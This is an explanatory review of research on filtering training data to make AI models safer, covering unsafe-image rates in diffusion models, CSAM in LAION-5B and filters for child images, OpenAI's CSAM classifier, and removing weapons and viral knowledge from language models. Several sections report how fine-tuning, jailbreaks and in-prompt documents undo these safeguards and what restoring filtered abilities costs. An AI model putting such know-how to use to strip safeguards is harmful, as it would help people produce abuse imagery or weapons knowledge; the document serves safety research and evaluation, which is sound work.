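| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |
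| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 0.6% | 23.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 1.5% | 29.0% |

Harmless prompts produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, regardless of the training data. The training data made a difference only for adversarial prompts, which were meant to produce an unsafe image or were at least likely to. Many of these came from sites such as Civitai, where people share models and prompts, so they partly reflect real use. But adversarial prompts make up 90% of the test, so the overall percentages are far higher than an ordinary user would see.

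The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. Two models trained on the same 96,000 unsafe images, but the one with 1 million images in total produced unsafe output 26.2% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the one with 7.94 million. The training schedule helps to explain this. Every model trained for 100,000 steps on 256 images at a time, for a total of 25.6 million viewings. At a 1.2% share, about 310,000 of those were of unsafe images, whatever the dataset's size. To test whether the viewings themselves were the cause, Friedrich and colleagues trained a model with a 0.6% share for twice as long, but its rate of unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. The model trained on only 100,000 images produced unsafe output more often than its 1.2% share would suggest, possibly because its training data had too little variety.

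The effect levels off quickly. The researchers fitted a curve to the seven results, with p as the unsafe share in percent:

unsafe output (%) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The curve starts at 16.6% and rises by at most 10.6 points, reaching half of that rise at p = 1.2. It has four fitted parameters for only seven results, so it is more a description of the data than a law, but its shape means that the last unsafe images are the most worth filtering out. On a subset of 4,000 prompts, reducing the unsafe share from 1.2% to 0.6% lowered unsafe output by 1.6 points, and removing the remaining 0.6% lowered it by another 2.7.

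Filtering also worked better for some subjects than others. Weapons and drugs accounted for 37.5% of the unsafe images in the base dataset, but raising the unsafe share from 0% to 9.6% increased output in that category by only 0.8 points. Nudity rose by 2.4 points and violence by 2.1. Output of hate and self-harm images was not significantly linked to the amount of unsafe training data. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to learn what nudity or a wound looks like from examples, whereas humiliation depends more on how a viewer interprets the scene.

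Filtering hardly changed standard measures of image quality and of how well pictures matched their prompts. But the filter removed only 1.2% of the images, and these measures would probably not reveal a shift like the one OpenAI found in pictures of women. A model three times larger gave similar results, with 16.3% of its output unsafe after filtering and 19.7% without it.

### What remains after filtering

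The model trained without any images that LlavaGuard flagged as unsafe still had an unsafe output rate of 16.6%. To test whether LlavaGuard had missed unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues kept only images that all four classifiers rated safe, which removed another 14.7% of the dataset. Unsafe output fell to 13.6%. A majority of the other three classifiers had flagged only 1.0% of the images LlavaGuard passed, so missed images seem unlikely to account for most of the remaining unsafe output.

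Training on real photographs gave worse results. After the researchers removed everything LlavaGuard flagged from about 1.5 million MONET web images, a model trained on the rest produced unsafe pictures 23.1% of the time. Dataset size is not the reason, because a model trained on 769,000 synthetic images reached only 15.3%. The companies that made the synthetic images may have already filtered or restricted their generators, leaving fewer borderline scenes. Commercial developers that train mainly on photographs may therefore have more unsafe material left after filtering than the headline figure suggests.

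The text encoder made a large difference. It stays fixed while the image model trains, so whatever it associates with a word like "undressed" reaches the image model regardless of the filter. After using T5-Gemma as the encoder, Friedrich and colleagues repeated the experiment with CLIP, which is widely used, and SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to unlearn unsafe concepts.

| Text encoder | Filtered data | Original data (1.2% unsafe) |
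|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

SafeCLIP with unfiltered data did better than T5-Gemma with filtered data, and combining SafeCLIP with filtered data cut the rate from 20.6% to 9.6%. Brack and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that a model with the same image-generating component as Stable Diffusion 1.4 but a more capable encoder produced fewer inappropriate images. Developers have to choose the encoder early, though, because it is difficult to swap after pretraining.

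Even SafeCLIP left almost a tenth of the pictures unsafe. The researchers also tried to find a single direction in T5-Gemma's internal representations that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones. Removing it during generation did not help. The rate of unsafe pictures was 15.6% before and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. By elimination, the researchers attribute much of the remainder to the image-making part of the model, which may combine harmless elements into unsafe scenes.

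Later training can undo much of the gain from filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned every model on Alchemist, a set of about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated safe, and unsafe output rose in all of them. The fully filtered model went from 16.6% to 25.3%, about where the unfiltered model with 5% unsafe images had started. The model trained on the original 1.2% share rose to 26.6%, so the advantage of full filtering shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the models better at producing realistic pictures in general, including unsafe ones. SafeCLIP did not prevent the rise. In a shorter run, unsafe output rose by 9.4 points in the filtered model with SafeCLIP and by 8.7 in the one with T5-Gemma. The SafeCLIP model still ended lower, at 18.6% against 24.5%, because it had started lower.

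Speeding up a model can have a similar effect. Ziv and Sharif took FLUX Dev, an open-weight model that needs 50 steps to generate a picture, and trained a four-step version on LAION-Pop images filtered to those scoring below 0.2. On explicit prompts, the share of pictures with nudity rose from 25.6% to 32.8%. The filtered images probably didn't cause the increase, because Stability AI's own fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 was also less safe than the slow one.

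### Could the judges be wrong?

All the figures in *No Safe Dose* depend on automatic classifiers. If a classifier flags some harmless pictures, the measured rate of unsafe pictures will never reach zero, even for a perfectly safe model. This problem seems small, because only about 1% of the pictures generated from harmless prompts were flagged as unsafe. If the error rate were the same on adversarial prompts, it would explain only about one of the 18.3 points.

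It is probably higher there, however. A request for a bloody corpse may yield a sleeping man in a red shirt, and a classifier is more likely to misjudge such a picture than a photograph of a bicycle. There is some weak evidence for this in the training records. A quarter of the way through training, when its pictures were still poor, the fully filtered model had an unsafe rate of 33.5%. The rate fell to 15.6% as training continued on the same safe data. Malformed bodies that look like nudity or injury could explain the higher early rate, and the model may still have produced some of them at the end of training. In one of the fine-tuning runs, the researchers saw damaged images trigger the classifier.

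The four classifiers also disagreed about the fully filtered model. LlamaGuard-3 and the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker each flagged 9.2% of its pictures, LlavaGuard 16.6% and ShieldGemma 19.3%. They cover different categories, so the lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. With SafeCLIP, LlamaGuard-3 flagged only 3.9%. Classifier errors could plausibly account for a large part of what was still flagged after full filtering, but they would have to be very common to account for all of it. People would need to check a sample of the pictures to find out how common they are.

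The comparison between models is more reliable, because errors that affect all of them equally cancel out. All four classifiers rated the filtered model safest, followed by the model trained on data with 1.2% unsafe images and then the one trained on data with 5%.

Some of these differences may also be due to chance. The researchers trained the 0% and 1.2% models five times each and generated five sets of pictures from every trained model. Unsafe output averaged 17.7% for the filtered models and 21.8% for the others, which supports a real difference of about four points. But individual results for the filtered models ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%. The exact spread is uncertain because the first row and first column of the published grid contain identical figures for both models, which looks like a copying error. The 13.6% after the strictest filtering came from a single training run, so the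 three-point gap from 16.6% could be partly due to chance.

### What developers disclose

Friedrich and colleagues ran their prompts through 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Nudity stayed flat while hate and self-harm increased, which could mean that developers filtered sexual images and left other categories mostly alone, or that newer models are better at drawing whatever people ask for. The researchers could not separate these explanations because the training datasets are mostly proprietary and the companies' policies differ.

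Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their filtering. For DALL·E 2, OpenAI published the share of data removed and the reasoning behind the threshold. Stability AI named a public classifier and an exact cut-off so that others could apply the same filter. Black Forest Labs names the categories it removes, and Alibaba describes its filtering stages. When Ziv and Sharif looked for a sensible threshold of their own in 2026, they found that makers of image generators usually do not disclose details of their training data. Aubin and colleagues disclosed the most. They released the images in MONET with one detector's NSFW score for each, so anyone who considers the cut-off too lenient can set a stricter one.

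## Child sexual abuse material and the combination of lawful images

The law usually lets a developer decide whether to keep nudity or gore in its training data, but most countries forbid possession of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The harm continues after the abuse because the children are revictimised each time someone views the images, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Researchers also cannot legally generate CSAM to check whether a model can produce it, so they have to test filters on harmless substitutes.

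A model may be able to produce CSAM without having been trained on any, so finding and deleting the illegal images in the training data may not be enough to prevent this.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

The best-known case of CSAM in training data involves LAION-5B, the dataset from which Stability AI took its training images. LAION distributed it as a list of links, so anyone training on the images had to download them from the original websites.

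In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported many hundreds of known CSAM images in the collection. His paper, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), also described many new candidates, which outside parties then verified. The team used PhotoDNA, Microsoft's tool for matching the digital fingerprints of known images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped validate the findings, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

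404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned'* (2024) reports more than 3,000 suspected instances and 1,008 confirmed ones, or fewer than one link in a million. The count is a minimum because fingerprint matching misses new images. It is unclear whether so few images changed what Stable Diffusion could draw, but anyone who had downloaded the full dataset probably possessed illegal images. Thiel told 404 Media that such a person would have CSAM "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it". Public chat messages showed that LAION's leaders had known such material might end up in their datasets.

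LAION took the dataset offline and in 2024 released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with thousands of links removed. The revised list helps people who build new datasets, but it doesn't affect copies already downloaded or models already trained on them. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, call retraining from scratch the gold standard for such models but consider it prohibitively expensive.

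### The argument from combination

US law defines CSAM as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. Lawful pictures of children are everywhere online, and so are lawful sexual pictures of adults. The case for filtering more than the illegal images runs as follows:

1. Image generators can combine things they learned from separate pictures.
2. Large web datasets contain both lawful pictures of children and lawful sexual pictures of adults.
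3. A model trained on such a dataset may therefore be able to produce CSAM even if the developer removed every illegal image.
4. To prevent this, the developer must also remove the children or the adult sexual content.

There is good evidence that models combine concepts. People use image generators largely because the generators can draw things they haven't seen, such as a giraffe in a raincoat. But Kale and colleagues cite research showing that a model needs a critical number of examples before it can combine concepts. If so, an imperfect filter might still work, provided it leaves too few examples of one of the concepts being combined. They list this as an open problem.

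The premise about web datasets holds for unfiltered collections. It is less true of datasets from which developers such as Black Forest Labs have already removed pornography and nudity, though the experiments on sexual images suggest that such filters miss a good deal.

The conclusion covers only what is necessary. Developers must find out by experiment how thoroughly to remove children or sexual content, and whether the removal lasts. Removing people altogether does seem to work. OpenAI researchers trained a version of GLIDE without pictures of people and could not get it to draw any, but few users would want an image generator that cannot draw people.

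Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend the narrower measure of removing depictions of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. Several large AI companies have pledged to follow their recommendations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing children would work. They chose to filter out children rather than sexual content because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct".

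### Finding the children in a dataset

Creţu and colleagues first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children. They counted anyone under 18 as a child and included paintings and pictures showing only part of a body, since a model could learn a child's shape from a sculpture. Some methods estimated ages from faces. Others searched captions for words such as "toddler", or asked an AI model whether a picture or its caption included a child.

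They tested the methods on two sets of pictures that people had labelled. One was a sample of 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a public dataset of captioned web images. The best results on it were:

| Information used | Children detected | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The method in the last row flagged a picture if either an image model or a long word list indicated a child. This detected more children but also produced the false alarms of both. For instance, the word list matched "brat" inside "celebration". On the other test set, 2,000 pictures from the LAION-Face dataset, the best method detected 92.4% of the children.

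In a dataset of two billion images of which 7% show children, a filter that detects 94% of the images of children would miss more than 8 million of them. Filtering also takes a lot of computation. Filtering the 34.3 million images of LAION-Face took eight GPUs nine days, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. At that rate, two billion images would take about 100,000 GPU-hours, two-thirds of what Gandikota and colleagues reported for retraining Stable Diffusion.

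The filter also removed many pictures that did not show a child. It removed about 617,000 pictures, or 27.2% of CC3M, and the researchers estimated that only about 151,000 of them, roughly one in four, showed a child.

### Measuring difficulty

A model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt, so Creţu and colleagues measured how many pictures a user would have to generate to be fairly sure of getting an unwanted one. Suppose each picture has a probability r of showing the unwanted content. If the attempts are independent, the probability that n pictures include at least one success is

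1 − (1 − r)^n

The measure of difficulty, Q, is the smallest n for which this reaches a chosen probability. The researchers chose 95%.

In a hypothetical case where r is 0.2, one picture in five succeeds. The probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^13 = 94.5% after 13 pictures and 95.6% after 14, so Q is 14. If a filter cut r to 0.001, Q would rise to 2,995. This is a big improvement, but a computer that takes five seconds per picture would generate that many in just over four hours.

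Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer decide how long misuse should take and work out whether the model meets that standard. For a standard of 20 years, at five seconds per picture, r would have to be below about one in 42 million. Nobody could confirm such a low rate by looking at samples. Even if 900 pictures contained no successes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 300. Testing can therefore show much more easily that a filter is too weak than that it is strong enough.

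### Children wearing glasses

The researchers used "a child wearing glasses" as their harmless stand-in. Like sexual content, glasses are a separate concept that the model has to combine with "child", and they can change how recognisable the person is. They trained models from scratch on CC3M and LAION-Face, with and without filtering, and kept everything else the same. They used the same detection method for both datasets because the best method for LAION-Face would have taken too long.

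They then had people, mostly recruited online, judge the pictures. Each rater scored their confidence that a picture showed a child wearing glasses on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, and any score above zero counted as a success. Raters also estimated the child's age.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Training images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Children detected by the filter | 93.9% | 87.3% |
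| Pictures of children left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Their share of the filtered dataset | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Q for the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Q when users searched more systematically | 9 | 7 |
| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |

Filtering lowered the raters' confidence by 2.4 points for CC3M and 2.1 for LAION-Face, after the researchers accounted for differences in picture quality and style. But a user still needed at most 12 pictures to have a 95% chance of success. Needing 12 pictures means that between 22% and 24% of the ratings counted as successes, even though only 0.6% of the remaining training images showed children.

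The jump in apparent age makes these successes harder to interpret. The average apparent age was about 15, so raters probably disagreed about whether many of the pictures showed a teenager or a young adult. A picture counted as a success even if the rater was only slightly confident. The formula also treats r as the chance that a new picture succeeds, but here r partly reflects disagreement between raters about the same picture. A stricter criterion would have given a higher Q. But the law also protects 15-year-olds, so an older apparent age does not make the failure harmless.

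Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well for commercial models, because a filter with the same detection rate misses more pictures of children in a larger dataset. They cite the lower Q for LAION-Face as support, but this is weak evidence because LAION-Face also had a less effective filter and consists entirely of pictures with faces.

How far the results carry over from glasses to CSAM is less certain. The researchers acknowledge that CSAM is more complex, and that their pictures always included faces and often little else. The real Q could be much higher than 12 for a model of this size. They also tested only one of the two options in the argument from combination. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with sexual content removed, or with both removed.

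### Closed and open-weight models

Creţu and colleagues conclude that removing images of children from the training data gives closed models limited protection. A higher Q slows users down and gives a company more opportunities to notice what they are doing. The researchers tested filtering without the checks on prompts and images that a hosted service would add. How much protection filtering and these checks would provide together is unknown.

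The researchers conclude that filtering doesn't protect open-weight models, because fine-tuning undoes it. After they fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary pictures of children, Q was one higher than for the unfiltered model on CC3M and the same on LAION-Face. The children in the resulting images still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models, so the filter still had some effect, but it would hardly hinder anyone. The researchers argue that a defence for open-weight models should make this kind of retraining take about as many resources as training a model from scratch, whereas their fine-tuning took a tiny fraction of that.

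Filtering also did not measurably protect particular children. The researchers adapted filtered and unfiltered models to draw three child actors who became famous after the training data were collected. Raters were about equally confident that pictures from either kind of model showed the right child. For ethical reasons, only five members of the research group rated the pictures, and there were ten per model for each child, so the study could have missed a small difference.

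To test whether a perfect filter would do better, the researchers needed a concept that was certainly missing from a model's training data. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character released after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No request they tried, including detailed descriptions, produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of it, 87 out of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name contains the Spanish word for "kitten", which might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled and got 85.

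This supports the argument's first premise, because the model combined a character from one round of training with glasses from another. It also suggests that a complete filter could prevent people from misusing a closed model through requests alone. But a cartoon character is easy to filter. There is no sharp visual boundary between 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds, so even a filter that made no mistakes about age would leave pictures of adults who look younger.

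### Mothers and playgrounds

Removing pictures of children also removes whatever else they show. Creţu and colleagues asked the models for pictures of a "woman", a "mother" and a "playground", 50 times each. The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because every picture in that dataset includes a face and the faces in playgrounds are mostly children's. The CC3M model did not have this problem. More than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds remained after filtering.

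"Mother" became easier to draw, perhaps because fewer of the remaining pictures also included a child. But the mothers looked older, and on LAION-Face both mothers and women appeared more often in paintings and other stylised pictures. The researchers also had the impression that more of the mothers wore head coverings, though they didn't measure this. A standard measure of image quality mostly showed no significant change, because it averages over many subjects. OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 2 had a similar side effect, removing more pictures of women than of men.

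Reducing false alarms only partly helped. With a more precise filter, the LAION-Face model's images of mothers and women looked much as they had without filtering. On CC3M, the more precise filter created new problems, including fewer recognisable playgrounds. Larger datasets would probably leave enough playgrounds for a model to learn from, but they would not correct a shift in the kind of mother the model generates, because that depends on which pictures the filter removes, not how many remain.

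### OpenAI's classifier for new abuse images

Companies use classifiers to find new CSAM that fingerprint matching misses. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways developers build them. Some train a classifier on real CSAM in partnership with an organisation legally allowed to hold it. Others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids handling illegal material but misses abuse images that lack the expected signals.

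OpenAI took the former approach for an image classifier that it released on 16 November 2026 and offers free to vetted organisations. It trained and tested the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US reporting hotline. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded pictures than the company's existing tool and find about the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be correct (1/0.52 = 1.9).

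Three companies tested the classifier early, and their figures measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, which is precision. SafetyKit reported that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall for one type of material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a figure that also depends on the company's rules.

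OpenAI published a model card with the classifier that describes its weaknesses, the most serious of which is a racial gap. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal caught 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. It therefore missed these images at two and a half to four times the rate for the others. No other maker of a CSAM classifier has published such figures, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI's is better or worse than the rest.

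ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. ROOST, which makes free safety software, is a launch partner for the classifier and employs one of Rodriguez's co-authors. Neither source's praise for OpenAI's openness is therefore fully independent, though both describe the classifier's shortcomings plainly.

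ROOST also notes that precision on test images can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. The difference would be extreme in a training set. If a classifier wrongly flagged a hypothetical 0.1% of the pictures in a collection like LAION-5B, it would produce about 5 million false alarms while finding at most a few thousand real cases. A developer could delete every flagged image without looking, but OpenAI approves only organisations that have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

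### The count for the first half of 2026

Between January and June 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counted 6,310 AI-generated pictures of child sexual abuse, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) says the figures cover only still images. It also reports that, by October, a service through which children can report sexual images of themselves had received 420 reports of pictures that the children believed someone had faked or altered, more than the 397 in all of 2025.

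More people may be making such images, but the IWF may also have become better at finding them. ROOST cautions that hotline figures reflect how much abuse material organisations detect and report, not the true amount. The IWF's count also does not show which models people used or how developers filtered the training data, so it cannot show whether filtering has reduced the number of these images.

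## Removing dangerous knowledge from text, and how long the effect lasts

Researchers who filter text about weapons use harmless stand-ins, as those who study abuse images do, but the effects of filtering text are easier to measure. Exam questions have right answers, so researchers can count how many fewer a model gets right when its training data is filtered. They can then train the model on the missing subject and measure how quickly its score rises.

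### Refusing and not knowing

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still have the explanation in its weights. Fine-tuning or a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a refusal) can extract it. If the model never learned the explanation, a jailbreak cannot extract it, and anyone who wants the model's help has to teach it first.

Unlearning methods try to produce the same ignorance in a finished model. One method, RMU, fine-tunes the model so that text on the unwanted subject triggers a random pattern of internal activity. Another, circuit breaking, pushes the model's activity on such text in a direction unrelated to the original one. These methods can work well until someone fine-tunes the model again. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments in which they were undone by at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after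 a small batch of examples.

Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo a safeguard by altering the model. To measure it, researchers choose an ability, such as answering virology questions, and an attack, usually fine-tuning on virology papers. The attack normally counts as successful when the model scores as well as an otherwise identical model without the safeguard. The effort can be measured in training steps, tokens, GPU-hours or dollars. The result holds only for the attacks the researchers tried, and a better attack may take less effort.

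### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

Anthropic's 2025 experiment measured how much weapons knowledge a filter kept out of a model. O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, also tried to put the knowledge back after filtering it out. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, with more instructive and specialist text in the last 50 billion. They targeted biology knowledge that could be relevant to weapons and tested for it with questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test Anthropic had used.

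The filter combined a blocklist with a fine-tuned classifier. A language model compiled the blocklist from 24,453 documents on the subject, and the filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from the list. The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the last stage. The milder version used the classifier only in the last stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

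The researchers had to fix the WMDP biology test before they could rely on it. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so a model that knew no biology could appear to know the subject. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared 1,076 questions that didn't show the options, and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

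The filtered models scored about as well as chance on the questions without answer options. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, though circuit breaking lowered scores further. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. Before any tampering, then, filtering was about as good as a safeguard added to a finished model.

The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added after pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could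 therefore remove a post-training safeguard by accident.

The 10,000-step attack was small, using 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost.

They also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents to include errors, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar with biological language, which helped them guess.

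### When the prompt supplies the answer

Filtering training data keeps knowledge out of a model's weights, but the model can still use that knowledge when it appears in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They asked each question twice, once on its own and once with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

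Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the text comes from. Models with both safeguards mostly failed to use the abstract, and they withstood some other attacks better than models with either safeguard alone. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstract, all the defences failed.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can give the model the right paper, or connect it to a search tool, could read the paper without any model. That is a good answer when the person only needs to look up a fact, but a weaker one when the hard part is understanding and combining several papers, since a capable model might do that for someone who could not. The experiment can't settle the matter because its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone holding the abstract, and its models were small and had no training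 as assistants.

The same weakness could be useful in a closed model. The researchers suggest that a company could train one filtered model and connect it to a library of dual-use papers only when a vetted scientist is using it.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if an article on greenhouse farming contains one sentence about food poisoning. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous skills, so the researchers removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the related subject of biology.

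The researchers removed tokens in two ways. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical words as context, but training ignores its errors in predicting them, so the model is not trained to produce them. Full removal also replaces each medical word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. This is more thorough but leaves gaps in the sentences.

The researchers trained a 224-million-parameter classifier to find medical words using the text on both sides of each word. The classifier needed this context to distinguish "virus" on a page about influenza from "virus" on a page about computers. They varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50% and trained a 521-million-parameter model on each version of the data. When both methods reduced medical ability by the same amount, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

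They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the filter's effect as a compute slowdown. This measure compares a filtered model with the unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally well:

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss

Suppose unfiltered models trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of computing have losses of 4.0, 3.5, 3.06 and 2.68 on medical text. A filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a loss of 3.5, which an unfiltered model reaches with 10. The slowdown is 1,000/10 = 100, meaning the filtered model takes 100 times as much computing to reach the same loss on medical text.

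For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, Rathi and Radford found a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold with full token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns were smaller for smaller models, because unfiltered models improve at medicine faster than filtered ones as model size increases.

These ratios look more dramatic than the underlying differences in loss, because loss falls slowly as computing increases. With the invented figures above, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about two-thirds higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss about a fifth higher. The exact size of the 7,000-fold slowdown is also uncertain, because it probably depends on extending the curve below the smallest model. Under the usual rule that training data should grow in step with model size, the largest model would have taken only roughly 900 times as much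 computing as the smallest.

Other tests also showed a large effect. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology. Models trained with token filtering answered common health questions correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One, for example, described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

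The 7,000-fold compute slowdown doesn't measure the work an attacker would need to do, because the filtered model already handles English, biology and reasoning and lacks only the medicine. Rathi and Radford measured that work separately by fine-tuning the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, the unlearning method. Undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing full token removal took 13 times as many.

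The figure for document filtering is far below the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues reported. The two experiments used different subjects, attacks and unlearning methods, so they don't contradict each other. Filter strictness may partly explain the gap. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford set the threshold where F1 was highest, which would have left more of the subject in the data.

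When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. In the larger models, a lower threshold made up for a poor classifier but somewhat reduced general ability.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer may still want a model to decline questions about a subject it knows nothing about, because a confident wrong answer about a medicine is also dangerous. One might expect that a model must recognise a subject before it can learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer all others.

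The model trained with full token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but handled ordinary requests the same way. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering gave the worst result, because that model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

The researchers suggest that the model trained with token removal only had to separate words it had practised from words it had not, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful. However, filtered models could tell medicine from other subjects but were worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble getting it to refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer those about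 another.

### Eighty dollars of computing

Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, but they then undid the filtering for very little money. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also contributed to the study by O'Brien and colleagues.

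A protein language model learns from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins, much as an ordinary language model learns from words. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release them with open weights, and some have left viral data out of the training set as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues tested this precaution on models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the dataset), while a narrower one removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11%).

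Unfiltered models predicted mutation effects better as they grew from the smallest size to the largest, for both viral and non-viral proteins. Models trained without viral proteins got 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% of it on viral ones. The effect was uneven across viruses, though. In one of the 3-billion-parameter models, a single family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences.

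The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins until they matched the unfiltered ones. The table shows what this took for one large group of viral proteins, assuming a price of $4 per hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. An exaFLOP here is a billion billion calculations.

| Parameters | Computing needed to restore performance | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOPs | under $0.15 |
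| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

Larger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning, but they also had more to recover, so the total cost rose with size. Maiwald and colleagues think this cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If it rose only in proportion to size, restoring a model a thousand times larger than their biggest would cost up to about $80,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. Nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far. Rathi and Radford suggest it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses.

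Fine-tuning restored part of the ability even without viral data. When the researchers trained a filtered 3-billion-parameter model to predict mutation effects using only non-viral examples, its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score, although the same training also improved the unfiltered model.

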